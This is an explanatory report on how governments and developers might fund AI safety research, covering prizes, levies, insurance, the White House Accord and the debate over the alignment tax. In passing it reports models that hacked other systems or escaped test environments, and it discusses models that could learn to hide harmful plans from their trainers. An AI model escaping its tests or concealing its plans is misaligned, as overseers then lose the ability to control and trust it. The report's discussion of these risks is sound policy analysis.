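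The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress allowed it up to $10m in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Most frontier developers are American, which gives the center an advantage that the British institute can't buy. According to Founders Pledge, President Trump ordered the government in June 2026 to evaluate new models' hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge still describes such agencies as small teams that need to grow quickly.

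Canada, which in 2024 promised C$50m over five years for its own safety institute, also gets more from its money by joining the Alignment Project, because it can use an international review process without having to build one and still fund researchers at home. Canadian funds support four Canadian researchers whom the project selected, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta where two of them work. The drawback is that strong projects elsewhere can't use the Canadian money.

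### Paying for results

To award a grant, a government has to guess which team will succeed. If it offers a prize instead, teams judge their own chances, and the government pays only if one of them succeeds.

Prizes are not necessarily cheaper. Suppose that a safety problem would cost a team £10m to work on, and that each team has a 20% chance of solving it. Funding five teams would cost £50m, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be

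1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If the government offered a prize instead, each of the five would have about a 13% chance of winning it, after allowing for ties. The prize would have to be about £74m to make entry worthwhile. The government would have a 67% chance of paying out, so its average cost would again be £50m. It would pay nothing if all five failed, but more than £50m if any succeeded.

Each team also needs £10m before it can enter, which a frontier developer can afford but a university usually can't. Cautious teams would want a larger prize to cover the risk. Prizes therefore work best for problems that many people can attempt cheaply, or that rich companies could solve but have neglected.

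A purchase commitment offers a market instead of a single payment. The best-known example concerns pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis and used to kill hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Vaccine makers saw little profit in supplying poor countries. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a binding commitment to spend $1.5bn on suitable vaccines, and it worked as follows:

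1. Experts at the World Health Organization specified the vaccine. It had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious cases in the target region, including three that they named.
2. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine qualified.
3. Manufacturers agreed to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each.
4. The donors added another $3.50 to the price of the early doses. A company that promised 15% of the target supply could earn 15% of the $1.5bn.
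5. Companies earned the money only when countries ordered the vaccine.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Three vaccines qualified, more than 150 million children received them, and they saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Use of these vaccines in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than use of rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The comparison is suggestive, but the vaccines also differed in other ways. Two of the three were well advanced before the commitment began, so the commitment probably did more to get factories built than to get vaccines invented.

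### Which safety problems could have a prize

The vaccine commitment depended on a precise specification and a reliable way to check whether a vaccine met it. Some safety problems have both, but few of the most important ones do.

| A prize for… | How a judge would check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A firewall with a proof that it is secure | A small, trusted program checks the proof | The proof covers the wrong property |
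| New ways past a model's safeguards | Try them on the model | Finding flaws doesn't fix them |
| A safeguard that resists attack | Pay expert attackers to try for several months | A later attacker finds another way in |
| A tool that detects hidden aims in a model | Plant some aims in test models and see whether the tool finds them | Aims that arise naturally look different |
| A method for aligning AI far more capable than people | Nobody knows | Everybody learns too late that it doesn't work |

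A formally verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading candidate for demonstrating ARIA's tools, suits a prize well. A proof may take years to find, but a computer can check it, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. The remaining difficulty is specifying exactly what the firewall should do. Ammann points out that as machines do more of the checking, more depends on the specifications and assumptions that people give them.

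The safeguard in the third row is harder to judge because the absence of a successful attack proves little. A government could hold back part of the prize for two years and pay it only if nobody broke the safeguard in that time. The winner would then have reason to look for weaknesses that the judges had missed. New models might replace the one the safeguard protected during those two years, so the rules would also have to specify whether it must work on the new models.

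A purchase commitment also needs a customer who wants the product, as health ministries wanted vaccines. A government could likewise promise to buy verified firewalls for its own power grids and water systems. The natural customers for an alignment method are a few frontier developers, and paying for its invention wouldn't make them use it. The government could pay for each model that includes the method, much as the donors paid for each vaccine dose, but it would have to inspect the models to know whether the companies had used it.

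Britain already has a scheme that buys from AI start-ups, the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, which invites them to tackle problems such as hospital waiting lists and cybersecurity. The competition gives officials practice in writing specifications for AI products that don't exist yet, although it isn't a safety prize.

### Whether public money replaces private money

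Crowding out happens when public spending leads somebody else to spend less. If a government spends £10m on research that a company would have funded anyway, the company has £10m more for other things, possibly including capability research. Something similar happens with everyday faults in Tsoy's model, where firms that use an AI model cut their own safety training when its provider does more.

Evidence from other kinds of research is fairly encouraging. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied defence research in rich countries and found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5% to 6%. Britain is counting on an even stronger response in another programme, which aims to draw in £1.5bn of private money with £500m of public money, according to a ministerial letter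 published by UK Parliament. That is a target for general research, not a result.

Safety research may respond differently. When the government funds military electronics, a company can hope to sell it the finished product, but a published alignment method gives the company less to sell. The Alignment Project has nevertheless attracted money from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, though they might otherwise have given some of it directly to researchers.

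Public money can also crowd out private research by raising researchers' pay. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that much American government research funding went into higher salaries for scientists, because the supply of scientists grows slowly. He estimated that earlier studies had overstated the benefits of such spending by as much as 30% to 50%. The risk is greater in AI safety, where public institutes, charities and companies compete for a small number of experienced people. Funding mathematicians and economists who haven't worked on AI before, as the Alignment Project does, should reduce that risk.

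Funders can try to avoid projects that would happen anyway. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not otherwise take place, but applicants have a strong incentive to say that theirs qualifies. ARIA used a better test in 2025. It looked at how fast commercial models were improving and concluded that companies would soon provide what it was about to buy. The same reasoning favours spending public money on slow, exploratory work that companies have had years to take up but haven't. If a government funds a company's own safety research, it could require the company to report its safety staff and compute before and after the grant, which would at least show whether the company had cut them.

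## Making developers and other countries share the cost

Taxpayers pay for grants, institutes and prizes, although a few companies create much of the risk and people in other countries get much of the benefit. A government could instead require developers to do more safety research, charge them to fund it, make them insure against disasters, or share the cost with other governments.

### A required share of research budgets

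*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and argued that companies couldn't solve the open problems just by training bigger models.

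The proposal was an appeal, and no frontier developer has publicly adopted it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute came closest, but the company disbanded the team meant to use it. In the March 2026 count of staff at four developers, safety staff made up 3.4% of the workforce, about a tenth of the target, though headcount is only a rough guide to research budgets.

A newer version of the idea sets minimum shares of compute instead of money. The AI Futures Project has proposed one minimum for transparent safety research and another for customers. Gan compares two sources of compute for safety research over an imagined 18 months leading up to AI that surpasses human scientists. Capability research stays on schedule if the compute is taken from customers, but slows if it is taken from capability research itself. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level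 of capability, but customers wait longer for better models.

Which source of compute is cheaper depends mainly on what happens to the capability researchers' chips at the end of that period. If most of them can switch to serving customers, every month of delay is expensive, so the compute should come from customers. In Gan's baseline, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after the switch, and below that, compute should come from capability research too. If capability research initially takes more than 64% of compute, it is the cheaper source either way. This seems to be true of the developer whose accounts showed that at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

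In Gan's scenario, customers could give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months. If the developer used more of the resulting safety compute early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. Gan also finds that little is lost by fixing a share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

### Relabelling and audits

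Suppose a developer spends $9bn a year on capability research and $300m on safety research, so that safety gets 3.2% of the total. The developer could report a share of one-third in several ways:

| What the developer does | Capability research it reports | Safety research it reports | Safety research it actually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for new safety research | $9bn | $4.5bn | $4.5bn |
| Moves money out of capability research | $6.2bn | $3.1bn | $3.1bn |
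| Relabels $2.8bn of existing work as safety | $6.2bn | $3.1bn | $0.3bn |
| Counts most training runs as production instead of research | $0.6bn | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |

The last two cost almost nothing. Relabelling would be easy because the research that Bengio and colleagues want the money to cover includes robustness, honesty and reducing bias, which developers already work on to sell their products. Bengio and colleagues also note that some kinds of robustness improve as models get bigger, so a developer could argue that a large training run was partly safety research.

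China has tried something similar with ordinary research, giving large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a set share of sales. The economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu found in 2021 that other expenses relabelled as research made up about 24% of the research spending companies reported. AI developers could probably relabel more, since the same experiment often serves both safety research and commercial development.

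An auditor could check the total fairly well. According to research that Gan cites, regulators can detect and measure compute, and cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one. They can't see the developer's purpose. To determine that, an auditor would have to sample projects, read the plans researchers wrote beforehand and ask what result would count as success. If success means a higher score on a test that any more capable model would also pass, the auditor could refuse to count the project as safety research. This rule would exclude some useful alignment work, but a looser one would let in much of what companies do anyway.

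A regulator could make the last trick in the table harder by counting all compute as research unless it serves customers. It could also require a fixed amount of safety compute instead of a share of the total, so that a developer would gain nothing by reporting a smaller total.

### A levy on AI companies

Under a levy, a public fund chooses the projects, which gives companies less opportunity to relabel their own work as safety research. Every developer pays, so none can free ride on the others.

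Stanford's AI Index put private investment in US AI at $285.9bn in 2025, and a 1% levy on it would have raised $2.9bn. The table compares that with a levy on two other sums from the earlier estimates of capability spending. The last column uses the rough estimate of $250m to $400m a year for current safety research.

| What the government charges 1% on | Size | Yield | Multiple of current safety research |
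|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training at leading developers (round figure) | $100bn | $1bn | 2.5 to 4 |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9bn | $2.9bn | 7 to 11 |
| All AI spending worldwide, 2026 (projected) | $2.52tn | $25bn | 60 to 100 |

The $2.9bn is nearly three times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, but less than 1% of the $310bn a year that Jones's analysis supports. Directing it would take 29 grantmakers handling $100m a year each, so a government would probably have to phase the levy in or let the money build up.

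A levy this small would barely slow anyone down. By Gan's formulas, if a developer cut its capability compute by 1% to pay it, the 18-month period would last about two days longer.

Choosing what to tax is harder than choosing the rate. A charge on training compute falls on the developers of the largest models and spares the hospitals and shops that use AI. But it could also encourage capability research, because developers could reduce their bills by finding more efficient training methods. A charge on revenue is easy to check against company accounts, but it misses a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house or gives it away.

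Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest taxing tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, at the point of sale. A country could then collect the tax wherever people use AI, even if the developer's computers are abroad. Tax officials would first check token counts from outside the company and could later inspect its systems. The proposal is meant to protect tax revenue and living standards as AI takes over people's work, and it sets no money aside for safety research. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax could stifle innovation and that a tax on training compute may be better. Another drawback for a safety fund is that customers would pay the tax, while capability research would go untaxed.

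Other causes are competing for the same money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI tax would give government oversight a steady source of revenue, but the US proposals it describes have different aims. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental projects. Another bill would take company shares to start a public wealth fund.

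Steady revenue would help a field in which Britain's main grant programme didn't hold the second round it had promised. But the levy would raise less in a crash. If investment fell by 80%, the $2.9bn would drop to less than $600m, so the fund would need reserves.

### Subsidies and tax credits

A subsidy lowers a company's cost of doing safety research instead of taking money from the company. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $300m on safety research and is considering another project that costs $100m and would bring it $80m. A 25% tax credit cuts the project's cost to $75m, so the developer goes ahead. But the government pays the credit on the full $400m, so it spends $100m to get $100m of extra research. The economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence on ordinary research credits in 2000 and also found that each dollar of credit produced about a dollar of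 new research.

The government could pay the credit only on spending above the previous year's level, which would reduce the cost in this example to $25m. Companies could then spend less in one year to claim more in the next. They would also have the same reasons to relabel work that they would have under a required share.

Tax credits work best for projects that would almost be profitable without them. Exploratory research needs a much larger credit. In the earlier example, where a result costs $100m and is worth $30m to each developer, the credit would have to exceed 70%. The government would then also pay at least $210m towards the $300m of research that the company would have done anyway. Start-ups that lose money owe no tax on profits, so they would benefit only if the government paid the credit in cash.

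Tsoy finds that subsidising a model's provider can also lead the businesses that use the model to spend less on safety themselves, whereas a legal minimum raises total safety spending but reduces profits.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

A levy or a general tax credit applies equally to careful and careless developers. Trout makes this complaint about the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. An insurer can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them until they improve.

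Insurers also fund safety research when it reduces claims, but they have a free-rider problem too. If one insurer pays for a discovery, its rivals can use it to offer the same customers lower premiums. Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophes and encouraging them to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the mutual were the only insurer in the market, all the developers would pay for its research and benefit from it.

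Trout sets several conditions:

- **A narrow requirement.** It would apply to a few frontier developers and to named catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the use of AI to make biological weapons.
- **Large policies.** Each would provide at least about $2bn of cover, and the insurer could not exclude the named risks.
- **No self-insurance.** Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.
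- **A financially strong insurer.** A high credit rating would make it harder for developers to push the insurer into charging too little.
- **Clear liability.** The law would say who must pay for the harm, preferably even if that company had not been negligent.

Several insurers would compete to sell policies of around $100m, and most would wait for claims before studying the risk. Above about $500m, insurers would probably refuse to sell cover. Trout wants the government to use that refusal to push developers into forming a mutual. If developers didn't form one, the government would make insurance companies pool the risk, and developers would pay higher premiums.

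The liability rule affects research more directly. Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if its precautions fall short of the industry's usual standard. A single insurer would have little reason to fund research that raised the standard, because its own customers would find the higher standard harder to meet.

The US nuclear industry is Trout's main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute that does inspections and research, and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The insurer now uses the inspections to set premiums. Sceptics point out that the operators already had liability insurance when the accident happened, which suggests that the inspections and the threat of tougher regulation mattered more than the insurance.

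Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for policies of a few hundred million dollars. If a mutual charged the same rates for $2bn policies, five developers would together pay it $600m to $1bn a year. If it spent a tenth of that on research, the budget would be $60m to $100m a year, two or three times the Alignment Project's first round of grants. The tenth is only an illustration, and a mutual should charge less than an ordinary insurer because it returns its surplus to its members.

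Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doesn't expect a mutual to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its members' current products. It would be more likely to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities and methods of controlling untrustworthy AI agents. It would also have little financial reason to prevent damage beyond its policy limits, or human extinction, which would leave no one to file a claim. A mutual could therefore replace some public spending on near-term safeguards, but the government would still have to fund most exploratory research.

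### The White House Accord

The United States has so far asked companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later announcements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

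1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on them with the administration in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

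None of the Accord's reported terms requires research spending, whether as a share of the budget, an amount of compute or a payment into a common fund, but the Accord may still lead to some. Its signatories commit to ensuring that their models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways, and three of them had recently reported incidents in which models did so or escaped their test environments. A company that takes the commitment seriously may have to pay for research into preventing this, though it could also comply by hiring more people to watch its models.

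The agreement creates no new legal requirements, although Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The public may want more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress ever required a minimum share for safety research, the new auditors and board committees could help check that companies met it.

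### Sharing the cost between countries

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that all six signatories of the Accord are American. The Accord therefore doesn't apply to developers elsewhere. Governments have the same reason as companies to let others pay. Suppose ten equal countries each pay $1bn into a safety research fund, and every dollar it spends prevents $3 of harm, spread evenly among them. Each country pays $1bn and gets $3bn of protection. But a country that drops out saves $1bn and loses only $0.3bn of protection if the other nine keep paying. Unless one country would gain enough to pay for the fund alone, as in Olson's "privileged" groups, the fund may never start.

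A formula for contributions changes this calculation. If every country must match what the others pay, one country's extra dollar brings in nine more, and the $10 buys it $3 of protection. The particle physics laboratory CERN has a similar system, in which each member state pays according to its national income. A formula doesn't stop a country from leaving, but CERN's members have a reason to stay because their scientists can use its machines and their companies can win its contracts. An AI safety laboratory could likewise offer members posts for their researchers, computing time and a vote on what to study, while publishing its results for everyone.

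A pooled laboratory would also avoid some duplication, and it could attempt projects too big for any one member. Buying compute together would help smaller countries most. But every member would want a say over the location, the staff and the research programme, which could make the laboratory slow. The field changes quickly enough that ARIA had to cancel a competition within about a year of starting it. A fund that supports existing teams, as the Alignment Project does, can start sooner and change direction more easily.

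CERN's founding agreement rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results available. A safety laboratory that included rival powers could hardly promise to share all its results, because some of them, especially in alignment, would make AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues also note that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work at all. The laboratory would then have to borrow frontier models from companies in its member countries or become another frontier developer by training its own.

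Rival countries could more easily co-fund work that is separate from capability research, such as testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms. Close allies could share more, much as they share intelligence. Keeping an alignment method secret protects a country's lead, but it leaves rivals with less controllable systems, and accidents with those systems could affect other countries.

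## The claim that safe AI takes years longer to build

Grants, levies and prizes pay for research, but they may not be enough if a safe system takes much longer to build. A developer that did the research and applied it would then finish behind one that did neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated this worry precisely enough to test in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, published in February 2017 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that was among the first to study alignment.

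### The claim and its threshold

Yudkowsky compares two projects that have the same ideas and similar compute. The careful project builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but keeping its chance of success above 25%. The reckless project cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. He claims the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50% more "serial time", or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time, as opposed to hours of work that several people can do at once.

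If the reckless project takes T years, the minimum delay is the smaller of 0.5T and 2 years:

| Reckless project | Careful project, at least | Delay, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 3 years | 4.5 years | 18 months |
| 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 12 years | 2 years |

Yudkowsky's claimed minimum delay is two years only if the reckless project takes four years or more, and it gets shorter as AI development speeds up. In Gan's scenario, racing companies take 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, so the minimum delay over that period is nine months. Anyone who says safe AI takes *years* longer is going beyond Yudkowsky's claim, unless they also expect development to be slow.

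Yudkowsky doesn't say when to start counting development time, and a percentage of that time depends heavily on the starting point. A company that counts from its founding has a much longer baseline than one that counts from the day it knows how to build the system.

A 25% chance of success is a low standard, since the careful project could fail almost three times out of four. A government that wanted a 99% chance would presumably have to wait longer. But the careful project can stop at a limited system, while the reckless one has to reach unlimited superintelligence.

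Real developers are somewhere between the two. Suppose the reckless path takes 24 months, the careful path takes 36, and a company taking its present precautions would need 27. A rule requiring the careful path would delay the company by nine months, not twelve.

Yudkowsky wrote for readers who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, the view that an AI can combine almost any goal with any level of intelligence. On that view, alignment is extra work, because making a system more intelligent doesn't give it the goals its developers want. People who expect an AI to behave well simply because it is intelligent will reject the claim before they get to the arguments for it.

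### Comparisons with other engineering

Yudkowsky argues that careful engineering normally takes much longer than careless engineering. The Arbital article lists six demands that usually add at least 50% to development time, including avoiding even one catastrophic failure and working in situations that nobody can test in advance. Several of these demands would apply to an advanced AI at once.

His examples include space probes that nobody can repair after launch, hospital equipment, and OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers review code unusually strictly for security. He also suggests that surgeons would work faster if they operated on large plants and were allowed to kill 10% of them.

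Most of these are guesses, and some compare different technologies, such as a nuclear power plant and a coal plant, instead of safe and unsafe versions of the same one. They also come from fields known for expensive safety measures. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) gives examples where safety is cheap. Builders use fire-resistant materials even in buildings much larger than anyone first had in mind, and engineers fix garbled signals with error-correcting codes that need little computation.

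The one example with a real figure is NASA, which has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. But cost is not time, because a bigger budget can pay for a bigger team. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives a formula for converting one into the other, based on 161 software projects. For an average large project it is

months = 3.67 × (person-months)^0.328

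A program of 100,000 lines takes about 587 person-months, or 30 months for a team of 20. If safety adds 50% to the work, the formula gives 34 months for a team of 26, which is only 14% longer.

| Work, compared with the careless version | Calendar time by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 14% longer |
| 2 times | 26% longer |
| 3 times | 43% longer |
| 3.4 times | 50% longer |
| 100 times | 4.5 times as long |

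The last row extrapolates the formula too far for the exact number to be reliable, but NASA's code very probably took more than 50% longer. Smaller increases in cost don't come near Yudkowsky's threshold.

The secure operating system seL4 is a better test than OpenBSD because its developers published what it cost. It is a kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer) with a mathematical proof that its code is correct. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) reports that seL4 cost less than $400 a line. Pistachio, a similar kernel with no proof, cost between a third and half as much. By the formula, seL4 would have taken 26% to 43% longer to build than Pistachio, just under the threshold.

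Older methods of building high-assurance software cost about $1,000 a line, by one company's estimate, and gave less certainty. The formula implies that they would take roughly 70% to 95% longer than Pistachio took, well over Yudkowsky's threshold. Research on verification may therefore have brought this kind of software below the threshold.

The $400 leaves out one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the kernel took about 25 person-years with that work included, and the group thinks it could do it again in under ten. Whoever builds the first safe superintelligence will have to do the one-off work too. The kernel also has an exact specification, while nobody has one for how an advanced AI should behave. It has fewer than 9,000 lines, and its developers say that the effort of proving code correct grows roughly with the square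 of the code's size.

Yudkowsky also writes that most of the cost of a rocket goes on stopping it from exploding. SpaceX's Falcon 9 casts some doubt on that. NASA (2015) reports a cost-model estimate of $4.0bn for developing the rocket, or $1.7bn with a more commercial approach. SpaceX says it developed the rocket from scratch in four and a half years for just over $300m, according to Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much*. NASA didn't analyse the difference in detail, so it is unclear how much of the higher estimate was for safety and how much for ordinary overhead.

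The rocket also illustrates Yudkowsky's side. SpaceX had learned from its smaller Falcon 1, which failed on its first three launches. The developers of a superintelligence might not survive their first serious failure, so they would have to find the problems in advance, which is slower.

### The steps a careful project would take

The Arbital article also lists tasks that would slow down a careful project. Yudkowsky wrote it before today's large language models existed, and some of it no longer applies.

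| Step imagined in 2017 | What frontier developers do now | Does it still take extra time? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a second AI to inspect the first | OpenAI and Anthropic run monitors on their models | Some, though much of the cost is compute |
| Avoid large neural networks wherever people must understand a component | Build the whole model as a large neural network | Developers skip it |
| Keep the AI off the internet and off other companies' computers | Rent cloud computers and let models browse the web | Developers mostly skip it |
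| Have people review every major action | Ask for approval of some actions | Yes, and more as AI gets faster |
| Build in human values as a separate set of features | Train a model that has already learned many human concepts from text | Less than Yudkowsky expected |
| Stop and rebuild after a surprise, instead of patching | Sometimes hold back a model that fails its tests | Yes |

A step that developers skip may still be necessary. Today's models work without these precautions, but that doesn't show that a superintelligence, which no company has built, would be safe without them. Companies that skip them may just be closer to the reckless path than to the careful one.

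The change in the fifth row is the most important. In 2017 it seemed likely that developers would have to work hard to get a concept such as "harm" into a machine. Language models now learn such concepts from human writing, and people can give them instructions in plain English. But a model that understands what people want may not act on it, so developers still have to train it to do so and check that the training worked.

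Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote a similar list in July 2017, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. It is a better guide to current systems because Soares imagined an AI made of neural networks and trained as a whole. In his scenario, the AI could be improving itself within a year if the team were reckless, so Yudkowsky's threshold would be six months.

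Soares then describes discoveries that could each delay the team by months. The team might want an alarm for dangerous thoughts but be unable to read the system's thoughts. It might forbid the system to think about deceiving people, and find that the system can no longer ask its programmers useful questions. Or the system might be so easy to trick that the team has to redesign and retrain it before letting strangers use it. Developers have since encountered versions of the first problem, in models whose reasoning is hard to interpret, and of the last, in jailbreaks.

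Some of the other problems look dated. Soares worried that the system might be unable to phrase its questions in words people understood, which is now one of the easiest things to get from an AI. In later comments, Soares calls the list narrow and says the real difficulty comes earlier, when developers may see signs that a model is planning harm but have no idea how to fix it. If they trained the model until those signs disappeared, they might only teach it to hide its plans.

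Yudkowsky's more general argument is that engineers who don't know which part of a system will fail have to strengthen all of it. Some Roman bridges have lasted two thousand years because their builders used far more stone than they needed. The space shuttle had far more parts to strengthen, and the failure of one rubber seal was enough to destroy Challenger. The argument is a good reason to expect a delay, but it also suggests that better interpretability tools would shorten the delay, because a team would know which parts it could leave alone.

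He also thinks people who expect a short delay are making the usual planning mistake of forgetting that something always goes wrong. But reckless projects run late too. If a reckless project is scheduled for 20 months and takes 30, and a careful one is scheduled for 22 and takes 33, the careful one still takes only 10% longer. The argument works only if safety work overruns by a larger percentage than capability work, which is likely when the safety methods are newer.

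### The alignment tax

The alignment tax includes computing power, money and lost performance as well as time. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, took the idea from Yudkowsky and described it in a 2019 talk as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists this phrase as the first recorded use of the term.

LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system is as good as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to use the unaligned one. With an unlimited tax, alignment makes the system useless, and people have to choose between an unaligned AI and none. The actual tax is probably somewhere between these extremes.

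Christiano distinguished two ways to respond to the alignment tax. Companies and governments can accept it, for example by agreeing not to use a system until it is aligned. Researchers can also reduce it, by improving the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by learning to align the kinds that already exist. Most public research funding goes toward efforts to reduce the tax. Pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, gives developers time to do the extra alignment work.

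### How the tax could rise and fall

Some safety problems have a solution that people find once and then reuse cheaply. Others never end, as in computer security, where each new technology brings new ways to attack it. Cotton-Barratt thinks that most technologies have some of each, and measures the tax as the total that developers need to have spent on safety, divided by the total they have spent on capability. An invented example shows how it could change:

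| Total spent on capability | Total safety spending needed | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $0.1bn | 1% |
| $100bn | $50bn | 50% |
| $1,000bn | $60bn | 6% |

The tax starts low because a weak system can't do much damage. It peaks while researchers are still working out how to make powerful systems safe, then falls to a long-run level when developers mostly apply existing methods. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI to come when systems are somewhat more intelligent than people.

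If this is right, a fixed share can fall far short when it matters most. Safety spending equal to a tenth of capability spending would be plenty in the first and last rows, but would supply only $10bn of the $50bn needed at the peak. Bengio and colleagues proposed one-third of research budgets, or one dollar for safety for every two on capability, which would be just enough at the peak.

Even if governments have the money, it may not be enough at the peak. If the field could use only $10bn a year well, it would need about five years to do the work in the middle row, even if companies got there in one year. Either capability research would have to slow down, or safety researchers would have to start years before the peak.

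Cotton-Barratt thinks that companies and countries will find it hardest to agree on paying for safety if the safety tax has a high peak. A sudden or long peak would also make agreement harder. A tax that never rises above 0.1% should cause little trouble, but if safety ever needs 1,000 times as much investment as capability, only very serious cooperation would be enough.

The amounts needed also depend on how much risk people accept. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% might take only a little more for a well-understood technology but many times more for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt also warns that a curve like this leaves out serial time, which matters because researchers may be unable to start some safety work until a capable enough system exists to study.

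### Safety as part of a product that works

Many developers think Yudkowsky's comparison is artificial, because nobody can sell a model that ignores instructions or insults customers. On this view, a project that cut every corner would end up with an AI that didn't work, so it wouldn't reach a useful one any sooner.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can make a system more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which every leading company adopted because it made chatbots more useful. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training improved the abilities of large models but worsened those of models with fewer than about ten billion parameters (learned numbers). The post also cites a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities were mutually exclusive.

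One commenter replied that this kind of training rewards a model both for being helpful and for avoiding harm, and that most of the commercial gain probably comes from the helpfulness. A company that trained only for helpfulness might get a model that customers liked even more, because it would refuse less often. Another commenter pointed out that a technique can improve a model and still carry a tax, if the company could have improved it more by spending the same money on something else.

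A third commenter separated questions that people often lump together as the "alignment tax". One is how much today's alignment work raises or lowers a model's usefulness. Another is how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI (one powerful enough to change the world) than a dangerous one. Alignment work can make today's models more useful even if a safe transformative AI is much harder to build. Training that makes a chatbot polite and useful is evidence about the first question, but Yudkowsky's claim is about the second.

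Still, the objection weakens his case about near-term systems. The more customers demand reliability, the more of the safety work a reckless company has to do anyway, and the smaller the gap becomes. The objection is much less convincing for rare catastrophes, which customers don't see.

### Safety work alongside capability work

Even a large amount of safety research need not delay a project if one team does it while another improves capabilities. Suppose capability work takes 24 months and safety work takes 18. If the teams can work entirely in parallel, the project takes 24 months, the same as it would without the safety work. If the last six months of safety work need the finished model, the project takes 30 months, which is 25% longer.

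The delay would reach Yudkowsky's 50% only if 12 months of safety work had to wait for the finished model, or if precautions slowed the capability team by 12 months. Whether either would happen is probably the most important disagreement about the claim. People who think researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker models should expect a short delay.

Soares gives reasons to expect a longer delay. Adding a feature to Twitter is much harder than adding one to a simple copy written in an afternoon, and a fix that works on a small model may likewise break something in a large one. Some problems might also appear only in more capable systems. Public funding can pay for more work on weaker models, but it can't give researchers access to a model that nobody has built yet.

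### AI that does the safety research

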